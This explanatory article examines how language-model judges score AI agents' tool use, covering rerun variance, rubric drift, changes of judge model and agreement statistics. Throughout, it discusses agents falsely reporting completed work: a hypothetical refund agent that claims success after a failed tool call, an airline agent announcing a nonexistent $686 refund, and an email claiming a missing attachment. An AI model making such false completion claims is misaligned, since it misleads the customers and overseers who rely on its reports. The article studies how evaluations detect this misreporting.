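# LLM judges of agent tool use: rubric drift and credit for hallucinated task completion

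## How a language model scores an agent's tool use

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It looks up records, edits files, sends messages or moves money by calling other software, and it reads what that software returns. One attempt at one task is an agent run. Developers need to know which runs succeeded, but reading through each run by hand is slow, so they often give a second language model the record of the run and a written scoring standard, and take its decision as the result. The second model is the judge, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Peng, Qi and colleagues point out in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) that judges' decisions are used in benchmark tables, in the monitoring of deployed systems and in the reward signal that trains new models.

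Such a score can go wrong in two largely unrelated ways. The judge may apply the same rubric differently when it scores a second time, or months later. It may also pass an agent that falsely reports that it finished the work.

### From task to total score

In a hypothetical case, a customer of an online shop asks an agent for a $240 refund. The agent finds the order and calls the refund tool, which returns an error. The agent then writes "your refund has been issued" and closes the conversation.

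The trace is the full record of this run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The final report is the agent's closing message or, in some systems, a status field where the agent writes "success" or "fail". The system state is what the shop's database contains after the run, regardless of what the agent says, and here it contains no refund.

To score the run, the developer needs a rubric, a written standard made up of criteria that are judged separately. The criteria might be that the agent found the right order, issued the refund, and told the customer the truth. A program then assembles the judge prompt, which contains the task, one or more criteria, part of the trace, and instructions on how to format the answer. In the template that Peng and colleagues used for coding agents, the judge has to return "success" or "fail" with a short reason. The judge's decision, on one criterion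 or on the whole run, is called the verdict.

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, combines the judge's verdicts into a weighted average. Each criterion has a weight w and a verdict y of 1 or 0, and the score for a task is the sum of w × y divided by the sum of w. The benchmark then averages these scores over tasks. With equal weights, a correct judge gives the refund run 1/3, because finding the order was the only one of the three criteria the agent met. If the refund has a weight of 3 and the other two criteria have a weight of 1 each, the score is 1/5. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports both a similar weighted score and a "perfect rate", the share of tasks in which every criterion passed. The refund run counts as zero in the perfect rate. The weighted average alone doesn't show whether every run was half finished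 or some were perfect and others failed completely.

The total score also depends on how an evaluation handles judge replies that do not parse. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that build business software, drops the affected criterion from both the numerator and the denominator. Peng and colleagues instead assign a random label and keep the item in the count.

Two judges with different inputs would score the refund run like this:

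| Criterion | In fact | Judge that reads only the final report | Judge that checks the tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent found the right order | yes | pass | pass |
| The agent issued the refund | no | pass | fail |
| The agent told the customer the truth | no | pass | fail |
| Total, equal weights | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |

The first judge's mistake comes from its input rather than its reasoning. It reads the same sentence that a successful run would have ended with, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. A stricter prompt could make it fail the run for lack of evidence, but then it would also fail every genuine refund that ends with the same words. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk, took correct runs, and changed one step in each while leaving the reply as it was. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply returned the same verdict,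 confidence and written rationale for the faulty run and the clean one in all 151 pairs, with the model set to pick its most likely output each time.

### What the judge sees

The judge's score therefore depends heavily on what its prompt includes, and designs differ widely. *LifeSearch* shows its judge only the final research report, which is reasonable where the report is the product. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents against required procedures, compared a "trace-blind" judge, which gets the question and the answer, with a "trace-aware" one, which also gets a list of tool results and has to decide whether they support every factual claim in the answer. The trace-blind judge can check an answer only against what the model learned in training, which may help with a question about a public code repository but not with whether a particular shop refunded a particular customer.

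*MyPCBench* gives the judge the complete action history and every screenshot in order, in a separate call for each criterion. Long traces are expensive to process, though, so many pipelines shorten them. *CocoaBench* (2026) uses a judge to sort failed runs by type of failure, but first removes the screenshots and truncates most tool observations at 600 characters, so the judge doesn't see any error message that appears after the cutoff.

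A developer can also withhold the agent's own words from the judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) ran judges on customer-service traces under several conditions, including the full trace, the trace without its closing message, and the trace with all of the agent's prose removed, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool outputs. *SaaSBench* gives its judge evidence from the finished system, such as a listing of the code, the last response from the web server or a picture of the rendered page. Judges may also receive information that the agent never had, as in one of Advani's conditions, where the prompt opens with the benchmark's own specification of the task.

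A judge's score depends on its instructions as well as its inputs, and an instruction can miss a case it seems to cover. The judge prompt in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) requires a verdict of "incomplete" whenever the agent falsely implies that it invoked a tool. In the refund run, the agent did invoke the tool, but the tool failed, so that instruction alone would not cover the run. The prompt in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) comes closer because it lists execution errors in the tool responses as grounds for failure. It also allows a third verdict, "unsure", for answers that the judge cannot verify, which would be the right verdict for a judge that sees only the final report.

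Peng and colleagues instructed their human annotators to look at both the tool call and its returned result, and not to take a stated plan as proof of an action. In the prompt for model judges of coding traces, they included the whole conversation but listed the assistant's messages, reasoning and tool calls as the basis for the evaluation. That list doesn't include a tool's error message, though a careful judge would presumably read it anyway.

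### Why not use a program

A program could check the refund without a judge by querying the payments database for a $240 refund on the right order. This kind of program, called a state check, compares the system's state with the state the task required and gives the same result every time. The benchmark behind Advani's customer-service traces, tau2-bench, scores a run 1 if the final state matches the specification and 0 otherwise.

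Many tasks have no such specification. One task in *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is to find the three best campgrounds in Yosemite with showers and no current closures, along with driving times from San Jose and a three-day weather outlook. Several answers are acceptable, and a stored answer key would soon be wrong because the facts change from day to day.

Even when the end state is easy to check, it doesn't show whether the agent followed the required procedure or wrote a truthful reply. In Mohammadi's refund task, an agent can skip the required eligibility check and still pay out the correct amount. He wrote a checker with eight rules over the tool calls. It caught every fault of four types, including skipped eligibility checks, but none of two others. In one of these, the agent fetched the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. Adding a rule that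 requires a fixed sequence of calls catches all 50 of those faults, but it also flags 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original checker had passed. The other type was an invented promise at the end of the reply, which the checker missed because it does not read replies. Developers turn to a language model largely because criteria such as "The agent told the customer the truth" depend on what a sentence means.

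### The judge in MCP-Bench

Wang and colleagues present a well-documented judge for tool use. Their benchmark connects agents to 28 live servers, with 250 tools in total, through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and outside software. Agents can take up to 20 rounds of tool calls on each of its 104 tasks.

In the first part of the scoring, programs compute the share of calls that name a real tool, the share whose parameters fit the tool's required format, and the share that return a result without an error. If the refund agent made three valid calls, two lookups and the refund, and one returned an error, it would score 100%, 100% and 67%. The 67% shows that a call failed, but none of the scores take into account what the agent told the customer about it.

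The judge, by default OpenAI's o4-mini, does the rest. It receives the vague, conversational task that the agent saw and a precise version that the agent did not see. It also gets an analysis of which tools depend on which, the final answer, the number of rounds, the list of available tools, and a summary of the execution trace. It gives six scores from 1 to 10, in three pairs:

- task fulfilment and grounding, which is the share of claims that the tool outputs support;
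- appropriateness of the tools and accuracy of their parameters;
- awareness of dependencies between calls, and efficiency, including the use of parallel calls.

The program averages each pair and rescales it to a range from 0 to 1.

The rubric defines its bands by proportion. A grounding score of 7 or 8 means that the tool outputs support 70 to 80% of the claims, and 9 or 10 means 90 to 100%. This has an awkward consequence for false reports. If the refund agent had also correctly stated the order number, the item, the price and the date of purchase, four of its five claims would have had support, and the rubric would place the answer at about 8. The one claim that matters to the customer costs the agent two points. (The task-fulfilment score should fall further, provided the judge notices the error.)

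The prompt also leaves the judge some latitude. It assigns a score of 8 for meeting 16 of 20 requirements, a defect rate of 20%, but elsewhere assigns a 7 for one error in five steps, which is also 20%. A judge can follow one passage in one evaluation and the other in the next without breaking the rubric. The judge must also default to 4 or 5 without strong evidence for a higher score, and count a portion of the work as zero if it contains a single redundant call. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) still uses the same bands in the same words.

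Wang and colleagues did anticipate one source of instability, since earlier work had found that the order in which a rubric lists its dimensions affects judges' scores. Their program shuffles the order of the three axes and of the scores within each, without changing the wording. It submits five shuffled versions to the judge separately and averages the results. To test this method, they had three OpenAI models score 50 tasks, and for each task divided the standard deviation of the three task-completion scores by their mean. The average ratio was 16.8% without shuffling and averaging and 15.1% with them. On a scale from 0 to 2, three human annotators rated their agreement with the judge's scores at 1.24 without shuffling and averaging and 1.43 with them.

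The gain is real but modest. The ratio measures only how much three different models disagree with each other, so it doesn't show whether each model's own scores are stable. Shuffling and averaging were only tested together, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. The annotators saw the scores before rating them, which is a less demanding test than having them score the runs blind.

### Two separate errors

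Suppose two judges each score the refund trace four times, and the correct total is 1/3. The first judge returns 3/3 every time, so its scores are repeatable but wrong. The second returns 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which vary but average to 1/3. Averaging repeated scores corrects the second judge's errors but not the first's. Peng and colleagues make the same observation about majority votes among repeated verdicts, which reduce sampling noise but cannot correct an error that the judge makes consistently.

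The second judge shows rerun variance, meaning that its verdicts differ when it scores the same trace again. Rerun variance is a form of rubric drift, which is any change in how a judge applies a rubric whose text has not changed, whether between repeated runs or over months. Developers can check for drift over months by rescoring an anchor set, a fixed collection of traces with trusted labels, on a schedule.

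A judge can also score systematically lower or higher than a reference, a tendency called severity. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which scores the values that agents display in their actions, three psychologists applied a fixed rubric to 100 agent traces without seeing the judge's scores. The humans and the judge agreed exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, most often the humans gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the judge tended to give full credit for half-met criteria. Rerunning the judge would probably not reveal this tendency.

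Before any judge reads the refund run, it already contains a different kind of error, a false completion claim. This is a final report of finished work that the tool record or the system state contradicts. Advani calls it "false success" and describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. If the refund agent had written "the refund did not go through, and I have passed your case to a colleague", the run would have been an honest failure and earned 2 of 3 points on the example rubric, one more than the false claim.

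A false pass, by contrast, is the judge's mistake of passing a run that failed. An agent's false claim does not always lead to a false pass. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent sent a new employee a welcome email saying the staff handbook was attached. The tool call contained no attachment, and the judge, which had access to the call, marked the criterion as failed.

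### Measuring a judge against the truth

To find out how often a judge errs, someone has to establish what really happened in a set of runs and compare. Say that a shop has 100 refund runs, of which 80 succeeded and 20 failed, and that the judge returns these verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Run failed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

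Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, 76/80 or 95%. The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that it passes, 8/20 or 40%. Mohammadi uses "sensitivity" differently, for the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. Plain agreement is (76 + 12)/100, or 88%, which looks high despite the 40% false-pass rate.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups equal weight. It averages sensitivity and the share of failed runs that the judge fails, which here gives (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5%. A judge that passes everything scores 50%. The correction matters because real sets are often lopsided. The coding part of Peng and colleagues' benchmark has 698 criteria that the agent met and 145 that it did not, so a judge that always answered "success" would agree with the labels 83% of the time.

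Cohen's kappa measures how much of the agreement exceeds chance. In the table, 80% of runs are true successes and the judge passes 84% of runs. Two independent sources with those rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 70.4% of runs. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between humans, whose labels often supply the "truth" in such studies. Peng and colleagues' two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808, before the researchers settled the disputed cases.

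Some judges state a confidence along with the verdict, which lets evaluators rank runs from least to most suspect. Advani combines the two into a suspicion score. If the judge's confidence is c, the score is 1 − c for a verdict of "completed" and c for "not completed". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

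Suppose the judge answers "completed" for five runs, with confidence of 0.60 and 0.70 on the two that failed and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.65 on the three that succeeded. Subtracting each confidence from 1 gives suspicion scores of 0.40 and 0.30 for the failures and 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 for the successes. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a failure and a success, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Yet the judge passed both failures, so its false-pass rate is 100%. A good AUROC means that the judge's confidence helps distinguish failed runs from successful ones, but a developer who reads only the verdicts gets no benefit from it.

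## Why an unchanged judge gives different verdicts on the same trace

A developer who scores the refund trace twice with the same judge, rubric and prompt may get a fail the first time and a pass the second. Some of this rerun variance comes from a setting the developer controls. The rest probably comes from the provider's computers, which the developer can't inspect or change.

### Sampling temperature

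A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. Token i has probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where the sum is over all tokens and T is the temperature.

Suppose the judge is about to write its verdict on whether the agent issued the refund. The token "fail" has a score one point higher than "pass", and no other token is plausible. The judge writes "fail" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling.

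Many judges write a rationale before the verdict, and each token they write becomes input for the next. A token sampled early in the rationale can therefore affect the verdict more than the sampling of the verdict itself. For example, if a trace contains a failed refund call, a rationale that happens to open with the tool's error message will almost certainly end in a fail, while one that opens with the agent's call could end in a pass or a fail.

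*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how much of the variance temperature explains. Two OpenAI models compared pairs of chat answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at temperature 1 and ten times each at temperature 0. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the same judge's majority verdict on that question. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, so more than half of GPT-4.1-mini's variation remained.

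The verdicts varied much more on some questions than on others. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini on ten, but each judge departed from its majority verdict more than 20% of the time on eight other questions. Yagubyan made the test hard by choosing pairs of answers of similar quality.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation at temperature zero to the provider's systems, but the order of the two answers could also explain it. That order was random in each trial, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever answer came first. Its verdict could therefore change between trials even if its computation were repeatable.

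### What can still vary at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists three mechanisms that could make a hosted model's output vary at temperature zero.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the processors add numbers. The difference is usually harmless, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply continues from a different word.

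Another possible cause is routing. Some large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. If each sub-network has a limit on tokens per batch, other customers' requests may fill one and divert the judge's tokens elsewhere. The verdict would then depend partly on who else was using the service. The third possible cause is hardware, since a provider may spread requests over different generations of machines that perform the same calculation slightly differently.

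Studies have shown that an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same trace, but they have not yet shown why. Ayyagari cites earlier work that documents these mechanisms in language models generally, but treats them only as hypotheses about the judges, because customers cannot observe a provider's batches, routing or machines.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with GPT-4o mini as the judge in *MÖVE*, a German-language benchmark for public administration. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed, and scored 200 outputs per task (summaries, answers or topic lists) ten times each. The ten scores for each item still had a standard deviation that averaged 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. They note that OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs even with these settings.

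Not every set-up shows such variation. Mohammadi's reply-only judge in effect scored the same prompt twice in each of its 151 pairs, and the two scores always matched.

Replies with no usable verdict can also add to the variance. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of the replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had this problem because they reached the length limit before giving a verdict. Requiring a fixed reply structure removed nearly all of these failures. If an evaluation assigns a random label to such replies, as Peng and colleagues do, the verdict can change on the next run.

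### How often verdicts flip

Ayyagari's main experiment measured how much judges' verdicts vary even with the two usual precautions, a fixed model version and temperature zero. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and three of Anthropic's Claude models, all running on Google's cloud platform. They scored answers from ten models on three chat benchmarks. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the better one or declares a tie. On MT-Bench (80 two-turn conversations), it gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. Each judge scored the same answers ten times.

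Ten verdicts on one item form 45 pairs, and the item's flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ. If the judge picks one answer seven times and the other three times, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs differ, a flip rate of 47%. A single dissenting verdict gives 9/45, or 20%. The average flip rate over all items is the chance that two runs disagree on a random item. The conditional flip rate is the average over only the items on which the judge changed its verdict at least once. Yagubyan's percentages are not comparable with these because they measure the share of verdicts outside the majority, which is 30% for a seven-to-three split.

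| Judge | Arena-Hard: flip rate | Arena-Hard: conditional | AlpacaEval 2: flip rate | AlpacaEval 2: conditional | MT-Bench: change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 39.6% | 5.29% | 39.1% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 34.0% | 0.24% | 35.1% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 37.8% | 9.71% | 40.3% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 39.8% | not completed | not completed | 14.71% |

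The MT-Bench column shows how often two runs disagree about which of two models answered better in the first turn of a conversation, or whether the models tied.

A judge with an average flip rate of 5% can be much less dependable on some items than on others. On Arena-Hard, Gemini returned the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of items. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, and half of these items had a split of seven to three or closer. A developer who scores each item only once cannot tell which verdicts are unstable.

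The conditional rate hardly differs between judges, but the share of unstable items does, from about 19 of 5,000 (0.4%) for Haiku on Arena-Hard to 12.5% for Gemini. Ayyagari concludes that stability is a property of the judge, but the items and the reply format also seem to matter. In the pilot, Haiku compared two closely related Gemini models on 80 Arena-Hard prompts and answered in free text. Its flip rate was about 2.9%, some twenty times its rate in the main experiment.

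The true flip rates may be higher than those measured, because Ayyagari did not disable caching, in which a provider returns a stored reply to a repeated request. Any differences in caching between models could also explain part of the gap between Haiku and the rest. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and a larger one might make its verdicts more or less stable.

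The judges scored the second answer in each MT-Bench conversation without seeing the first turn, and their scores for these answers varied about twice as much between runs. Missing context may increase this variance, so shortening agent traces to save money could make verdicts less consistent.

### Why rankings change less than verdicts

With Gemini as the judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten reruns, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Changes in individual verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of items.

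For pass-or-fail verdicts, if the average flip rate is f, the average variance of a single verdict is f/2. When the judge is rerun on the same N independent items, the average score therefore has a standard deviation of √(f/(2N)). With a flip rate of 5%, that is 0.7 percentage points for 500 items and 2.2 points for 50. The choice of tasks usually adds more uncertainty. For an agent that succeeds on half of all possible tasks, the standard deviation from sampling tasks is 2.2 points with 500 tasks and 7.1 points with 50.

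Ayyagari's analysis of Arena-Hard supports the same conclusion. Six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate with confidence, and those six would remain too close even if Gemini always gave the same verdict on the same input.

Near ties are the exception. With Gemini as the judge, two Llama models won 39.6% and 39.3% of their AlpacaEval comparisons and swapped places in four of the ten reruns. Sonnet 4.5 placed a different set of models in its Arena-Hard top three in more than half of all pairs of reruns. Even Haiku's top five changed often, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

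Averaging gives no protection when a single verdict has consequences, such as blocking a software release or serving as a training reward. It also helps less when a run counts as a success only if every criterion passes, as in *MyPCBench*'s perfect rate. Suppose each of ten criteria has a 5% chance of getting a different verdict on a second scoring. If these changes are independent, at least one verdict will change in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of runs. The share would be lower if the unstable criteria clustered in a few difficult runs.

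### Judges that sample their replies

Agreement can be much lower when the judge is an open-weight model run with sampling. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three such models locally at a temperature of 0.6 and had each score the same texts three times. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with a news article, which resembles checking an agent's final report against its tool results.

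They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is interpreted like Cohen's kappa, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.8. On the summaries, alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. If each judge used both labels equally often, two of its runs would disagree on about 34%, 19% and 11% of summaries, respectively.

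On MT-Bench conversations, where the judges chose between two chat models, alpha was even lower, from 0.27 for Llama to 0.56 for Qwen. Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

Numerical scores vary too. When Yagubyan's two judges rated single chat answers from 1 to 10 at temperature 1, a score had a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points, so one run cannot reliably separate a 7 from an 8. Averaging five scores, as Wang and colleagues do in MCP-Bench, would reduce a ±1.2-point margin to about ±0.5 if the errors were independent.

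All of these flip rates and agreement figures come from chat answers, summaries and similar short texts, not from agent traces. It isn't clear whether judges would be more or less consistent on traces. A trace gives a judge more to read and more places where its rationale can differ between runs. But whether a tool returned an error is a factual question, and Yagubyan's judges were more consistent on factual questions than on coding or writing.

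### What repeated scoring can and cannot fix

Scoring each trace several times and taking the majority verdict helps when the judge is usually right about that trace and hurts when it is usually wrong. Suppose the judge is right about a trace with probability p, and repeated verdicts are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where the first term covers three correct verdicts and the second covers exactly two. This gives 0.896 for p = 0.8 and 0.104 for p = 0.2.

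| Chance that one verdict is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.012 |

Majority voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. If an agent writes "your refund has been issued" without issuing the refund, and the judge passes that run 80% of the time, a majority vote raises the false-pass rate to 89.6% with three independent verdicts and 94.2% with five.

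Majority voting can raise the total number of correct verdicts even though it makes the judge less accurate on difficult runs. If the judge is right with probability 0.8 on 90 runs and 0.2 on another ten, a single scoring gives 72 + 2 = 74 correct verdicts on average, and a majority of three gives 80.6 + 1.0, or about 82. With more votes, the average approaches 90. But the majority verdict on the ten difficult runs becomes more consistently wrong, and that consistency makes the errors look like settled cases.

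Haldar and Hockenmaier tested voting on the news summaries, using human labels as the reference. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent:

| Judge | One run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching sampling off harms accuracy, but the evidence is weak, since none of the losses is larger than one standard deviation between ordinary runs. Voting beat no sampling more clearly, by 1.4 to 3 points. A likely reason is that a vote pools several lines of reasoning, whereas a judge without sampling follows only one. Voting also helps only when verdicts vary between calls. A judge as repeatable as Haiku was in Ayyagari's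 main experiment will almost always return the same verdict on all three calls, so voting would triple the cost and rarely change the result.

The number of votes needed depends on the item. On Yagubyan's chat questions, a single verdict matched the judge's majority verdict over 50 trials 86.6% of the time. It took 11 votes to raise average agreement to 95%, and 15 votes to reach 90% on the less stable half of the questions. These figures measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published rankings, but after five identical verdicts, the chance that the next one will differ could still be roughly 45%.

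### Consistent but inaccurate judges

A judge that gives an answer the same score every time may still be a poor judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Each model scored every answer three times on a 0–100 scale, and nine people independently scored the same answers.

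| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human scores | Average error (points) | Average excess over human scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

The more consistent judge, LLaMA-3-8B, was also the less accurate one. Its scores for mathematics answers had almost no relation to the human scores, with a correlation of 0.026. The human annotators agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them, so disagreement among them cannot explain the judges' errors. More repeats would not have helped much, because Tiwari had already averaged each judge's three scores before comparing them with the human ones, and LLaMA-3-8B's were still 23 points too high. The setting is narrow, since all the answers came from GPT-2, a very small and old model. Tiwari also does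 not give the judges' temperature, which could explain much of their consistency.

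## How scores shift when the judge model is replaced

An evaluation may keep the same rubric for a year while the judge model changes several times. If the refund agent's success rate rises from 70% to 79% over that year, the agent may have improved, or a newer judge may pass more runs.

### How the judge changes under a fixed rubric

Developers request a hosted model by name. Some names, such as gpt-4-0613, refer to dated snapshots, which the provider publishes as fixed versions. Others, such as gemini-pro, are aliases that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of people's votes on chatbot answers, excludes 23 such aliases from its comparisons of unchanging models. A developer who requests a judge by alias can get a different model without changing any code.

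A dated snapshot avoids this problem only while the provider still offers it. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, scored an agent on a benchmark of everyday tasks whose official judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026 they could no longer access that model, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. Developers also replace judges deliberately, because they expect a newer model to judge better.

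*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes in how they handled some tasks. It tested the models' own answers, not their verdicts on other models' work.

Silent changes to a dated snapshot are harder to establish. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports one possible case. Agents adapted to the verdicts of a GPT-4o snapshot, and Liu measured how far the preferences they learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The effect was strong in all eight repetitions in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. Liu attributes this to a silent update by the provider. But the requests went through a reseller, and the effect returned when Liu used another service on 27 June. A temporary fault at the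 reseller would explain the results at least as well.

### Five version changes on the same essays

Better evidence comes from essay scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) had 12 judges from four providers score 2,377 student essays, three times each. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, although only Sunkavalli's own records confirm the registration date. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became inaccessible partway through when its provider restricted it as a legacy model, after it had scored all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones.

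The 12 judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model. Sunkavalli compared each pair on the 977 Portuguese essays, which students wrote as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Essays are scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Old judge → new judge | Change in average score (points) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
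| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores, and here it measures agreement with human scores. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would usually produce. Sunkavalli tested this by subtracting the old score from the new score for each essay. If the version made no difference, each result could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Sunkavalli therefore flipped the signs at random many times, each time recording the largest average shift among the five pairs. Every real shift exceeded 99% of these maxima.

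Scores can shift in either direction when the judge model is replaced. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient with one update and 133 points stricter with the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally able year groups, its records would show a 133-point decline in writing scores, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores.

Sampling temperature cannot explain most of the shifts, because changing it from 0 to 0.7 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points. Part of the cause may lie outside the models. All the judges ran on Amazon's cloud platform, some behind aliases, and a new model version there may come with different serving software. The judges also had to return scores without first writing a rationale, so the shifts might be different for judges that reason before they score.

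### Why correlation with human scores misses the shift

No pair passed the test for unchanged agreement, and in four of the five pairs the interval for the change in weighted kappa excludes zero. These results refute Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which an update would change a judge's severity but leave its weighted kappa within 0.02 of the old value.

The largest shift was from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which was 133 points stricter. A developer tracking only correlation with the human scores would have missed it, because correlation rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. Weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

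The reason is in the formula. For judge scores x and human scores y, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If a new judge adds a constant c to every score, x̄ also rises by c. Each difference x − x̄ stays the same, and so does r. For example, suppose people give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points, an old judge gives them 500, 600 and 700, and a new judge gives them 367, 467 and 567. Both judges have a correlation of exactly 1 with the human scores. But with a pass mark of 600, the old judge passes two essays and the new one passes none.

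Across the 12 judges, average severity spanned 219 points, while all the correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Weighted kappa does respond to an offset, but it doesn't show its direction. It rises when a judge's scores move towards the human scores and falls when they move away, whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

For judges of agent runs, AUROC can likewise miss a new version that has become more willing to pass every run.

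### Accuracy can stay level while verdicts change

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. The audit compared successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, and Qwen3 models of increasing size. On three of its four datasets, the judge had to pick the better of two answers, and the audit compared its choices with existing labels.

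Of 18 tests between neighbouring models, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy after correction for the number of tests. Both compared the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) with the next size up (4 billion). On one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine tests between MiniMax releases was significant, even without the correction, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

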